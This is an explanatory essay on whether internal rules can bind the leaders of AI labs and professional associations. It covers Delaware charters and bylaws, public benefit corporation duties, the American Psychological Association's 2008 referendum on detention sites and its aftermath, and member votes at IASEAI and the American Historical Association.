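# Can Internal Votes and Charters Bind the Leaders of AI Labs?

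## What makes an internal rule binding on a board

A company makes rules for itself through its founding charter, bylaws, board decisions and published policies, and a professional association does so through its constitution and its members' votes. Most of these rules cover routine matters such as quorums and terms of office. But members, employees, shareholders or founders sometimes try to use them to stop an organisation's leaders from taking on a particular kind of work, usually military or surveillance. American psychologists held a referendum in 2008 about work at detention sites. The statutes of some German universities ban military research. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people have tried staff ballots, shareholder resolutions, published pledges and a trust with power over the board.

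A rule binds leaders if they must follow it until it is changed through a set procedure and someone can enforce it against them. A court can enforce a rule, but so can a body with the power to dismiss the directors. A promise that leaders keep only while they agree with it does not bind them.

### Delaware and the authority of the board

An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs the relations between its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever its offices are. Most large companies choose Delaware, which has a flexible company statute and a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* puts the state's share at over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of American stock market flotations. The leading AI companies have also chosen Delaware. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and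 its business arm are both Delaware corporations, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), as is Anthropic, according to its share prospectus as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Exceptions include SpaceX, which has an AI division, and Tesla. Both are Texas companies, as Duke (2026) notes in *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas*. The choice of state can determine who can sue. Texas, for example, has enacted minimum shareholdings for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a federal court has upheld them.

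Any attempt to restrain a company's leaders must contend with the board authority rule. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, places the business and affairs of every corporation "under the direction of a board of directors", rather than its owners or staff, except where the statute or the company's own charter provides otherwise. Every state has an equivalent section, according to the law textbook on Open Casebook. Judges reinforce the rule through the business judgment rule, which the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Courts do not ordinarily review whether a board's decision, such as signing a contract with an army, was wise.

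Under the exception in section 141(a), a charter can take a decision away from the board. The section does not mention bylaws, and lawyers have long disputed how far shareholders can direct a board through bylaws they adopt.

### The ladder of rules

Internal rules belong to a hierarchy in which a higher rule overrides a lower one. Statute ranks highest and a petition lowest.

| Rule | Who adopts it | Who can repeal it |
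|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature |
| Corporate charter | The founders at incorporation; afterwards the board and the shareholders together | The board and the shareholders together |
| Bylaws | Shareholders or members; also the board, if the charter allows | The same people |
| Contract | The company and another party | Both parties, or one of them if the terms permit |
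| Board resolution | A majority of directors at a meeting | A later majority |
| Published policy | Executives or the board | Whoever issued it, or their superiors |
| Petition | Anyone who signs | No one needs to |

The corporate charter is the certificate of incorporation that the founders file with the state. A published statement of principles is not a corporate charter, even if it has "charter" in its title. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a charter may limit the powers of the directors and shareholders in any way that state law does not forbid, and may narrow the company's purposes.

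Changing a charter requires the consent of both the board and the shareholders. Under Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board must pass a resolution proposing the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process, as Open Casebook points out. The board can also reserve the right to drop an amendment that shareholders have approved, before it takes effect. It would therefore be hard for directors to remove a ban on weapons work from a charter on their own, and just as hard for shareholders to add one against the directors' wishes.

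Founders can also entrench a clause, making it harder to repeal than an ordinary rule. If a charter requires an 80% vote for some action, only an 80% vote can remove that requirement. Founders can also create a special class of shares, whose holders get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the special rights of their class. A nonprofit's charter is easier to amend by default. A majority of all the members of its governing body can amend it without anyone else's approval, unless the charter gives someone else a vote.

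Bylaws rank below the charter and cannot contradict it. Shareholders always have the power to make and repeal them. Bylaws contain most of a company's ordinary rules, including those on notice for meetings and the size of the board. Delaware also allows a board to adopt emergency bylaws that override the charter during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or another catastrophe. The statute's examples concern quorums, meetings and lines of succession, and reading them as permission to drop a ban on weapons would be a stretch. Still, a government would press hardest for a board to drop such a ban during that kind of emergency.

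Unlike the weaker kinds of rule, a contract gives an outsider a right to sue. The outsider might be a customer who has accepted limits on how it may use a product, or a trade union with a collective agreement. But the two parties can change the contract without asking anyone else, and courts more often award money for a breach than order a company to perform the contract. When a contract delegates authority to an officer or agent, section 122 of the Delaware Code makes that delegation subject to the board authority rule.

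Directors can adopt a ban by simple resolution and repeal it the same way. On a board of nine, five directors normally make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three directors can pass or repeal a resolution unless the charter or bylaws require more. Published policies are even weaker. Many of the best-known limits on military AI are policies of this kind, called red lines, in which a company publicly rules out certain uses. A company that misleads investors or customers about its policy may face a claim for deception, but it can still change the policy openly.

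Shareholders and members often vote on proposals that look like binding rules but are only advisory. An advisory, or precatory, resolution recommends an action and leaves the decision to the board, even if it passes with 90% support. Leaders who do not want to refuse a measure outright can also refer it to a committee for study or implementation, before or after its adoption, and the committee can delay it, narrow it or never act on it. Under section 141(c), a committee of directors can exercise most of the board's own powers, although it cannot change the bylaws, while a working group of staff or association members can only report.

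### Members, shareholders and employees

Associations and many other nonprofits have members instead of shareholders. Under the Delaware Code, the charter or bylaws of such a body determine who is a member and whether a member has full, limited or no voting rights. They can also grant a vote on only one specified transaction. Members with a vote can make and repeal bylaws. Depending on these documents, a referendum of members may bind an association's leadership or only advise it.

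Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, unless the charter creates classes with more or fewer votes. They elect directors, approve charter amendments and can make bylaws. Their strongest power is removing directors. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares can do this with or without cause, with two exceptions. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. And if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Whoever controls such a class can hold a board to a rule without going to court.

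American company law gives employees no vote as employees. Those who own shares vote as shareholders, usually with a tiny fraction of the total. A company can give employees more say, since bylaws may deal with their powers and a charter can create shares for them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes how Anthropic's charter does this with Class E shares, which give staff other than the co-founders votes on limited matters. But employees cannot grant themselves these rights, which must come from the people who already hold power over the charter or bylaws.

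### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of staff, customers or the public only as far as this serves shareholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company, but Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both PBCs.

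A board can balance interests, as the duty requires, and still sign a weapons contract. The statute also protects directors by treating them as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people the duty is meant to serve have no claim of their own. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the report goes to shareholders, and the board chooses the objectives and the measures of progress.

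That leaves enforcement to shareholders who have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Section 367 gives standing only to plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is on a national stock exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a large listed company, the $2 million threshold is far lower. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). At that price, a 2% stake was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million was worth about 24,100 shares, which a single wealthy investor or a modest group of employees could own.

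A plaintiff who is allowed to sue can still lose. Delaware's first decision on the duties of PBC directors came only on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The case concerned MPower Financing, which arranges finance for international students. The company was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal, arguing that it had not looked hard enough for a better one.

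The judge dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had complained only about price, and according to Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026), they needed to allege facts showing that the committee had failed to inform itself about all three interests it had to balance. This was a single ruling on a rescue financing, but the statutory protection covers any decision that calls for balancing. A shareholder who objected to a military contract would probably face the same obstacle, and a board with careful minutes would probably win.

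PBC status is not entrenched by default either. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed a supermajority of shareholders to become a PBC or stop being one. Cooley notes that the state has since abolished that requirement, so a company that wants stronger protection has to write it into its charter.

### Four questions

Whether a rule can bind a board depends on who can adopt, change, interpret and enforce it. A hypothetical case shows how an impressive vote may bind a board much less than it seems to, once these questions are answered.

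Suppose a Delaware company with 1,000 employees builds AI models. Its charter allows any lawful business and contains nothing about weapons. The staff organise a ballot, and 800 vote that the company shall do no weapons work.

The staff have no power to adopt such a rule, so their vote is no more binding than a petition, even if it is unanimous. To give the ban more force, someone else has to act. The chief executive could announce it as a policy, the directors could pass it as a resolution, or the directors could propose it as a charter clause and the shareholders approve it. Otherwise, the company can sign a weapons contract the next morning without repealing anything. If the board had adopted the ban by resolution in response to the 80% vote, a later majority of directors could still withdraw it at any meeting without consulting the staff.

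Management would also decide what "weapons work" means. The 800 may well disagree among themselves about whether it includes software that plans fuel deliveries for a navy, or a general-purpose model that an army uses to sort intelligence reports. If the ban had been a charter clause, the Court of Chancery could interpret it. Section 102 would also have let the drafters make the clause depend on a named outside body's finding.

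Employees have no standing to sue to enforce their own ballot. Those who own shares could sue over a breach of the charter or bylaws, but the contract would not break any rule in either document, and a complaint that it was a bad idea would fail under the business judgment rule. The staff could refuse the work or resign, and the loss of several hundred engineers might well change the directors' minds. This bargaining power can be considerable, but it lasts only as long as the staff are willing to use it. If the company were a PBC, the staff could argue that they are among the people its conduct materially affects, and that the directors must weigh their interests. The directors could weigh those interests, record in the minutes that they had done so, and still sign the contract.

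## The American Psychological Association's 2008 vote on work at detention sites

In 2008, members of the American Psychological Association (APA) used its bylaws to adopt a policy that its leaders opposed. They voted to bar psychologists from working at detention sites such as Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the United States holds terrorism suspects. The APA's leaders were then responsible for carrying out the policy.

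The APA is the world's largest organisation of psychologists. Its divisions and the state and provincial associations elect a Council of Representatives, which votes on policy, while a board of directors and a salaried staff handle everything else. Much of the evidence about what these leaders did comes from their own emails, some headed "Eyes Only". In 2014 the board hired a law firm to investigate the association's dealings with the government, and *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) quotes the emails at length.

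### The 2005 task force and the 2007 moratorium

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the President authorised the CIA to use what officials called "enhanced interrogation techniques". Interrogators deprived prisoners of sleep and forced them into painful positions, and those at the CIA also waterboarded them. Psychologists took part, some of them on the Behavioral Science Consultation Teams that advised interrogators at Guantánamo. Pope (2011) recounts in *Are the American Psychological Association’s Detainee Interrogation Policies Ethical and Effective?* that a Senate investigation found military psychologists had helped to develop the harsher methods. Pope, a former chair of the APA's ethics committee, had resigned from the association in protest.

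In June 2005 an APA task force met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically play a role in interrogations. Soldz and Olson, two psychologists who campaigned against the policy, write in *Psychologists Reject the Dark Side* that most of the task force's members came from the military and intelligence world. Stephen Behnke, the director of the APA's ethics office, wrote most of the task force's report during the meeting.

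The board adopted the report as APA policy less than a week later. As Pope describes, it declared an emergency under the bylaws and voted by email, so the council never had its usual chance to debate the text. An APA press release nonetheless announced that the council had endorsed it. The bylaws thus let the leaders make a policy on interrogation within days when they wanted one.

The leaders defended the policy by arguing that psychologists helped keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Opponents tried to change it through the council. In 2007 the psychologist Neil Altman proposed a moratorium on psychologists' work at American detention centres for foreign prisoners. Behnke drafted the board's rival motion, which condemned torture and listed forbidden techniques but allowed psychologists to keep working at the centres. He sent the draft to Morgan Banks, a military psychologist,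 before any of his APA colleagues had seen it.

Committees helped stop the moratorium. Seven APA boards and committees reviewed it and none supported it, although two asked for more information or a broader text instead of opposing it. Behnke, writing under a colleague's name, encouraged Altman to take the proposal through another round of committee meetings. Altman declined, and the ethics committee then gave his refusal as one of its reasons for asking the board to oppose him.

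Larry James, an Army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo, gained a seat on the council days before the vote. Several attendees remembered him saying that "people will die" if psychologists could not work at such sites. The council rejected the moratorium by three to one and passed the motion against torture almost unanimously.

### A petition under an unused bylaw

After losing in the council, the dissidents looked for a way to bypass it. Dan Aalbers, one of the dissidents, said in Democracy Now!'s *APA Approves Measure Banning Psychologists from Interrogations* that a psychologist at the University of Oregon had pointed out a bylaw that let members put a policy to a vote of the whole membership. Nobody had used the bylaw before. Aalbers wrote a resolution with Brad Olson and Ruth Fallenbaum, and they needed signatures from 1% of the members. The APA accepted electronic signatures,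 and the sponsors had more than enough within weeks.

The resolution barred psychologists from working in any setting that held people "outside of, or in violation of" international law, such as the UN Convention against Torture and the Geneva Conventions, or, "where appropriate", the US Constitution. It exempted psychologists who worked directly for the detainees or for "an independent third party working to protect human rights".

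The ban covered work at unlawful detention sites, even outside the interrogation room. A military psychologist who only treated prisoners, or only treated guards, would also have broken it. The ban did not cover interrogations at lawful sites, and it did not specify who would decide whether a site was lawful.

The staff had shaped the wording of every motion in earlier disputes, but this time the members had fixed the wording, so the staff focused on how a yes vote would be interpreted. They pointed out that the text did not mention ethics and attached no consequences to a breach. On 16 June 2008 the APA's recording secretary, Barry Anton, told the sponsors that the board had accepted their petition as proper. He wrote that an important consideration was the understanding that it was not intended to amend the ethics code. The association can discipline members for breaking the code's enforceable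 standards, but not for breaking a policy outside the code.

The board also decided to print statements for and against the petition with the ballot. One senior official wrote that most people at the APA saw such statements as the "kiss of death" for a proposal. According to the board's minutes, Anton was to choose an author for the statement against, but Behnke approached the first candidate himself. He dropped that author when the draft turned out to be conciliatory. Robert Resnick, a former APA president, took over with two colleagues, and the staff rewrote their text. The rebuttal sent to members under their names matched Behnke's draft word for word. Behnke told his colleagues that both sides could ask the staff for help, but only the petition's opponents had heard this.

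Hoffman and colleagues treat this as feigned neutrality, and the emails support them. But the leaders were open about the petition's weak legal force. Resnick wrote in a statement to all voters that "APA is clear that the petition, if adopted, is not enforceable", and the association posted a similar answer on its website in July. The Defense Department also issued a press release with talking points against the petition.

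Ballots went out on 1 August and were due by 15 September. The resolution passed by 8,792 votes to 6,157, or 58.8% in favour. The sponsors' allies said the turnout was the highest in the association's history (Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *American Psychological Association Members Pass Historic Ban on Psychologist Participation* (2008)). The 14,949 voters were still a small part of the membership, which Pope put at over 148,000 in 2011, though that figure may include people who could not vote.

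### What the leaders did with the result

The APA's leaders announced the result and then took charge of implementing it. They did not cancel the vote beforehand or veto it afterwards, as leaders of other organisations have done with such votes.

The APA's leaders first said that under its bylaws the resolution would take effect at the next annual meeting, in August 2009, according to JURIST's *US psychologist group bars participation in military interrogations*. Supporters called this an "egregious misreading" of the bylaws. The leaders soon softened their position. In autumn 2008 the APA's president, Alan Kazdin, wrote to President Bush that the new policy prohibited psychologists from "any involvement in interrogations or any other operational procedures" at unlawful sites. In February 2009 the council declared the resolution fully in effect, six months earlier than the leaders had first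 said.

Meanwhile Kazdin had appointed an advisory group to clarify the resolution's scope and suggest ways to implement it. All three of the resolution's sponsors were members. Behnke had advised his colleagues that at least half the group should be known to favour the resolution, because its supporters "will be counting bodies". The group met for two days in November 2008 and produced a consensus report with a range of options for the council. The sponsors pressed for some way to enforce the resolution. Ellen Garrison, a senior APA adviser who attended, told colleagues in January that she had successfully resisted this with the help of five members.

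The report still alarmed military psychologists. In February 2009, Banks emailed about 50 of them a message that Behnke had helped him write, warning that the report's recommendations, if they became policy, would require officers to violate their oath of office. The APA staff then arranged for the council to "receive" the report, which meant only acknowledging that it existed, because adopting it would have made its recommendations policy. The council received it on 22 February. James told a group of military psychologists that none of the report's "crazy language" would become policy, and called this the real victory.

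The council also gave the resolution a title, *Psychologists and Unlawful Detention Settings with a Focus on National Security*. The sponsors wanted the word "unlawful" because opponents had warned during the campaign that psychologists in ordinary prisons and hospitals might lose their jobs under the ban. Behnke wanted the word for a different reason. He wrote to Garrison that psychologists who saw it would either assume that the resolution did not apply to their workplace or ask a military lawyer, who would tell them that the site complied with the Geneva Conventions. James also thought the resolution did not apply to military psychologists, because in his view none of them worked at unlawful sites.

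The APA's central office next forwarded the advisory group's report to the association's boards and committees for "review and appropriate action". Daily Kos (2009) published extracts from their replies, chosen by a critic who had resigned from the association. The Board of Scientific Affairs complained that it was unclear what anyone expected of it. A committee on professional practice said it did not know enough to support the options, and worried about the cost. The committee on international relations believed the APA lacked the expertise or resources to advise psychologists working at sites that might be unlawful.

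None of these bodies voted the resolution down, but each could decline to act by saying the matter belonged to someone else. Since the council had only received the report, no one had an instruction to carry out. By August 2009 the sponsors were writing to members that "democracy is dying in committee". They urged members to press the APA's new president, James Bray, to tell psychologists at Guantánamo and Bagram airbase in Afghanistan that they were violating APA policy, which he could do without a committee.

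The rules account for only some of this.

| Step | What the rules or the resolution fixed | What the leaders chose |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Signatures from 1% of members; the board sets the time and manner of the vote | To print opposing statements, and to rewrite one of them |
| Force | A change to the ethics code needed a separate review and final council action | To propose no such change after the vote |
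| Starting date | The next annual meeting, on the leaders' reading | To announce August 2009, then bring the date forward to February |
| Implementation | No procedure, deadline or responsible officer | An advisory group, a report that the council only received, and referral to committees |
| Coverage | A legal test, with no one named to apply it | To leave the test to each psychologist and the military's lawyers |

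The leaders were probably right that the petition could not amend the ethics code by itself, because the council's rules required a separate review first. But the council could have started that review the day after the vote, and it had asked the ethics committee to look at a related change as early as August 2005. Since 2002, standard 1.02 of the code had allowed psychologists facing an irresolvable conflict between ethics and law to follow the law, including military orders. Many members wanted to add the words "in keeping with basic principles of human rights".

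Behnke and his allies spent years consulting on the standard. In 2009, when a colleague asked him where the discussions stood, he offered to bring her up to speed quickly and added, "Everyone else I am trying to slow down." The APA did not amend the standard until 2010. Before then, a psychologist ordered to serve at Guantánamo could have cited the code itself as an excuse.

The dispute over which sites the resolution covered was just as damaging. In February 2009, two days before the council met, the press reported that a Pentagon review had found Guantánamo in compliance with the Geneva Conventions. That August the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, Manfred Nowak, wrote to Bray that the prison was operating outside or in violation of international law, and asked him to invoke the referendum and request the removal of psychologists. Nothing in the resolution favored Nowak's judgment over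 the Pentagon's, so a military psychologist could accept all of it and stay in the job.

### The Hoffman report and the 2015 resolution

In 2013 the council consolidated several earlier resolutions into one and rescinded the 2005 task force report. But the new resolution kept the American government's definition of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which relied on constitutional protections that barely applied to foreigners held abroad.

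In October 2014, the *New York Times* reporter James Risen published a book with new evidence of the APA's ties to the government. The next month, the APA's board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, to investigate. His team reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people, according to *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation* (Rhodes, 2015). The team's 542-page report came out in July 2015.

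The investigators concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose, and had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists (Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*). The main motive was to please the department, which the investigators compared to a "rich, powerful uncle" (Courthouse News, *Report Finds Feds Colluding on Psych Ethics*). They also found that Behnke had trained psychologists for interrogation duty as a contractor for the department. In an interview with Psychiatric News, Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologised for "us not listening to the critics".

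Less than a month after the report appeared, the council voted 156 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, with seven abstentions and one recusal. James cast the only vote against. Eight years earlier, the council had rejected a narrower, temporary measure by three to one.

The American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* fixed the parts of the 2008 vote that had failed. It relied on the findings of the UN Committee against Torture and the UN Special Rapporteur, rather than the military's lawyers, to determine whether a site was lawful. Based on their reports, it named Guantánamo, secret CIA prisons known as "black sites", ships in international waters, and places where prisoners are interrogated under foreign jurisdiction. It also replaced the American definition of cruel treatment with the UN Convention's.

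The resolution also barred psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or otherwise assisting any national security interrogation, wherever it took place, and from advising on conditions of confinement that might facilitate one. They could still give general advice on humane methods. The council instructed the APA's leaders to write to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General, the director of the CIA and Congress, asking that psychologists be withdrawn from interrogations and that those at prohibited sites be offered other postings. The APA sent its letters that October, according to Common Dreams' *APA Letter Sends Clear Message Psychologists Reject US Torture* (2015).

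The 2015 text oddly states the ban on working at the named sites only in the passage that dictates what the letter to officials must contain. The lawyer Marty Lederman asked whether the ban therefore carried the same weight as the rest. Just Security's *The APA's Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists' Complicity in Torture* argued that it did, since the council would hardly have told the government about a policy it did not mean to have. Aalbers, who also wrote the 2015 text, explained that he saw no need to repeat the site ban, which made up half of the new rule, because the members had already approved it in 2008.

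As a compromise, the resolution allowed psychologists to treat military personnel at the prohibited sites. It also exempted interrogations by domestic police, because supporters feared that forensic psychologists would otherwise defeat the resolution. It amended council policy without adding a new enforceable standard to the ethics code, although it tied the interrogation ban to the code's principle of doing no harm.

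### The case against the ban, and against the report

Military psychologists had a better defense than the emails suggest. They mainly argued that a trained professional in the room could stop an abusive interrogation, and that removing such people would leave the prisoners worse off. Banks and a co-author wrote that it was "simply wrong" for psychologists to abandon work in which they could help both the country and the detainees. Some feared that social workers would be sent in their place. Others objected that the association did not normally tell other psychologists which employers to avoid.

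The argument has some force, but it depends on what psychologists at these sites did. The leaders could point to a few reports of a psychologist stepping in to stop an abusive interrogation, but there is more evidence of psychologists assisting in abuse. Soldz and Olson describe the case of Mohammed Jawad, a prisoner aged 16 or 17 who cried for his mother and talked to pictures on the wall. A military psychologist advising the interrogators recommended a month of "linguistic isolation". A professional who works for the interrogators can restrain them or help them, and the APA had no way to find out which was happening or to intervene.

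Another objection, raised by the APA's legal committee in 2007, was that an association of psychologists should not set legal criteria for where its members may work. An officer ordered to deploy to Guantánamo could not easily refuse on the grounds that a professional body disagreed with the Pentagon about the Geneva Conventions. The 2015 resolution partly addressed this objection by naming sites and outside authorities. It could not change military orders, so the APA asked the government to offer psychologists other postings.

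Some military psychologists remained angry after the 2015 vote. About 50 members of the APA's military division met separately in the convention hotel, where the division's president said that the wording was too broad and that the group might consider leaving the association. Others called the Hoffman report biased and political, Rhodes reported. After receiving comments on the report, Hoffman sent the board's special committee a list of revisions and corrections his team would make.

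The emails in the report show directly that Behnke rewrote the case against the petition and helped write Banks's message. The report's claims about hidden motives are weaker because they rest on inference. For example, the investigators thought it likely that Behnke had picked the advisory group's chair and made her look like a volunteer. Their evidence was that he had suggested her name a day before she offered her services. They also thought that James's seat on the council had been arranged so that he could speak, though none of the three people they asked confirmed this.

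Some of their findings favour the staff. They judged that Garrison's meetings with military psychologists in the summer of 2008 served to convey accurate information. Apart from one private conversation between Behnke and Banks, they found no evidence that the previous two years' secret coordination with the Defense Department continued that summer. The council's minutes and the committees' own comments are enough to establish how the vote lost its force, without the disputed findings.

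Opponents of the 2015 policy kept trying to loosen it. In 2016 some council members pushed to dismantle the prohibitions at the annual meeting in Denver, according to Physicians for Human Rights, a campaign group. The council was due to vote in August 2018 on another proposal to change the policy on detention sites. Human Rights Watch (2018) and other organisations urged the APA to reject it, warning that it would roll back protections against complicity in torture. The association voted to keep its ban on military psychologists at Guantánamo (Physicians for Human Rights' *American Psychological Association Maintains Ban on Psychologists at Guantánamo*). The council could have repealed the rule it had adopted, and the rule lasted because its supporters kept defending it.

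### What changed conduct

The 2008 vote did not by itself take psychologists out of Guantánamo. Five months later, the director of the consultation team there wrote to Garrison to complain about the advisory group's report. In August 2009 the sponsors said that psychologists were still working at the site. Interrogation policy had begun to change by then, but largely because Barack Obama had become president. He issued an executive order on lawful interrogations in 2009, and Hoffman and colleagues note that using psychologists in interrogations was becoming less critical to the department as the political climate changed.

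The scandal did more than the referendum to change the association. Seven years of argument after the vote had not produced an effective ban, but the council passed one within weeks of the Hoffman report. It probably would not have done so by 156 to 1 without the emails. The referendum still mattered, because it gave the reformers a text that members had already approved and a grievance against the leaders who had neglected it.

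Throughout this period the Pentagon decided who worked at Guantánamo, but it did respond to the positions the professions took. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association voted to discourage its members from helping with interrogations. Pope recounts that within weeks Pentagon officials said they would try to use only psychologists. The psychiatrists' vote had changed what the military did, but the work passed to psychologists. Kevin Kiley, a former Surgeon General of the Army, later told Hoffman's team that a similar stand by the psychologists would have been a "problem".

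The department also gave the APA's ethics code some weight. A 2006 Army policy cited standard 1.02 in telling psychologists that if the code conflicted with the law, they should try to resolve the conflict, consult others and, if that failed, follow the law. The American Psychological Association (2017) acknowledged in a letter to President Trump that the department used the code to define ethical practice for military psychologists. An enforceable standard in the code would therefore have reached the people at Guantánamo through the military's own rules, but the APA's leaders kept the 2008 vote out of the code, the one channel the Pentagon already recognised. In the same letter, nine years after the vote, the association was still asking the government to offer psychologists at such sites other postings.

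## Member votes that leaders cancelled, vetoed or followed

The APA's leaders could not stop the 2008 referendum, because a bylaw entitled members to hold it. Leaders of other organisations have had more control over member votes. In February 2026 the heads of an association for AI safety and ethics told a conference to expect a poll of members but, according to one participant, never held it. The council of the American Historical Association vetoed a resolution that members had passed by almost five to one. The board of the Co-op, a British supermarket chain, could have ignored its members' vote on trade with Israel, but did most of what they had asked for.

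### The poll that did not take place

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit that grew out of a steering committee led by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated organisation, it has more than 2,000 members and a Council that develops its policies.

On Wednesday 25 February 2026, the association was holding a conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to drop its red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance. At lunchtime Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had once worked in Russell's lab, asked Russell for a public statement (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Russell agreed to call a vote of the association's members and to announce it at the closing session.

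On stage Russell was more guarded. He said the association was "likely to be polling all of the members" on whether IASEAI should support Anthropic's right not to have its software used for purposes outside its contract, and that it would try to do so online if there was time. He said that whether Google and OpenAI should take the same stand seemed "up to them". Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, was firmer, telling the audience that "we will be asking the opinions of members" and sending anyone who had not joined to the membership desk. When he asked for a show of hands on making a statement, support was nearly unanimous.

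Nitzberg had also texted Turner the terms. The survey would close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of voters were in favour, Russell would sign a statement on the association's behalf. Otherwise, he would sign one personally and let others add their names. The members would therefore have decided only whether the statement carried the association's name. Turner paid the $75 membership fee so he could vote.

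On Thursday morning he could find no poll. Nitzberg told him that the association would have to act after the deadline. Anthropic published its refusal the same day, in Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). By Friday Turner had learned that neither Russell nor the association would say anything, and he lists the reasons Nitzberg gave him over time:

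- The association needed longer to draft a statement.
- It did not know which principle to cite.
- Joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons".
- Nitzberg wanted to work on the association's procedures for such situations first.
- Anthropic had made its own statement, so the association no longer needed to.

Turner accepts that drafting took time, as Russell had warned on stage it might, but this explains only the missed Friday deadline. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon went on for weeks, and Google did not sign its Pentagon contract for another two months. A principle was not hard to find either, since Russell had defended on stage a company's right to refuse a sale without the threat of "economic destruction".

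Turner gives too little weight to the concern about procedure. The association had been incorporated for only 15 months and had a Council to develop policy. Its leaders had thought of this poll over lunch and planned to close it the next night, with a threshold they had picked themselves. A members' association might reasonably not want to settle its positions that way. It could still have let Russell speak for himself, as the founder and chair of another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, did on the day of the deadline in *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026).

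This account comes entirely from one participant, Turner, who had lobbied for the statement and later resigned over Google's contract. The public announcement is the best-supported part, because Turner recorded the closing session and quotes it. He mostly paraphrases the private exchanges and warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions. The association does not appear to have published its own version.

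Turner mentions no bylaw that entitled members to a vote, and all he could do was keep messaging Nitzberg. If members had been covered by a rule like the APA's, which lets 1% of members force a ballot, about 20 people could have forced one. The vote would have missed the Pentagon's deadline, because the APA took three months from accepting its petition to counting the votes, but it could have finished while the lawsuit was still in the news.

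### The American Historical Association's veto

Members of the American Historical Association (AHA) can bring resolutions to the business meeting at its annual conference. Measures that pass go to the AHA's elected council, which has three options, according to the association's *Business Meeting Details*. The council can accept the measure. It can refuse to concur, in which case it must put the measure to the entire membership within 90 days and give the proponents and itself an equal chance to argue their positions. The measure then binds the association if a majority of those voting approve it. Or the council can veto the measure, in which case it only has to publish an explanation for members.

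On 5 January 2025, members at an American Historical Association meeting voted 428 to 88 for a "Resolution to Oppose Scholasticide in Gaza", after five people had spoken on each side. Scholasticide means the intentional eradication of an education system. The resolution opposed American funding of Israel's war and called for a permanent ceasefire and a committee to help rebuild Gaza's "educational infrastructure", according to the news report *American Historical Association overwhelmingly condemns scholasticide in Gaza*.

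On 16 January, the council of the American Historical Association voted 11 to 4 to veto a members' resolution accusing Israel of "scholasticide" in Gaza (World Socialist Web Site, *American Historical Association leadership vetoes members’ resolution condemning genocide in Gaza*, 2025). The next day, the council said that it deplored any intentional destruction of Palestinian universities, libraries and archives, but considered the resolution a breach of the association's constitution. In its view, the resolution fell outside the association's purpose, "the promotion of historical studies" through research, teaching, publication and the preservation of records. The American Association of University Professors condemned the veto as disrespecting the members' democratic will, Starr reports in *American Historical Association Council vetoes resolution accusing Israel of 'scholasticide'*.

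The council had a reasonable argument against the call for a ceasefire and the objection to military aid, which have little to do with promoting historical studies. Its argument against a committee to help rebuild schools and universities seems weaker, because the same clause of the constitution also covers "kindred activities in the interest of history". A court or an outside arbitrator might have upheld the veto, struck out part of the resolution, or let all of it stand. Under the association's rules, the council decided the question itself, although it was a party to the dispute.

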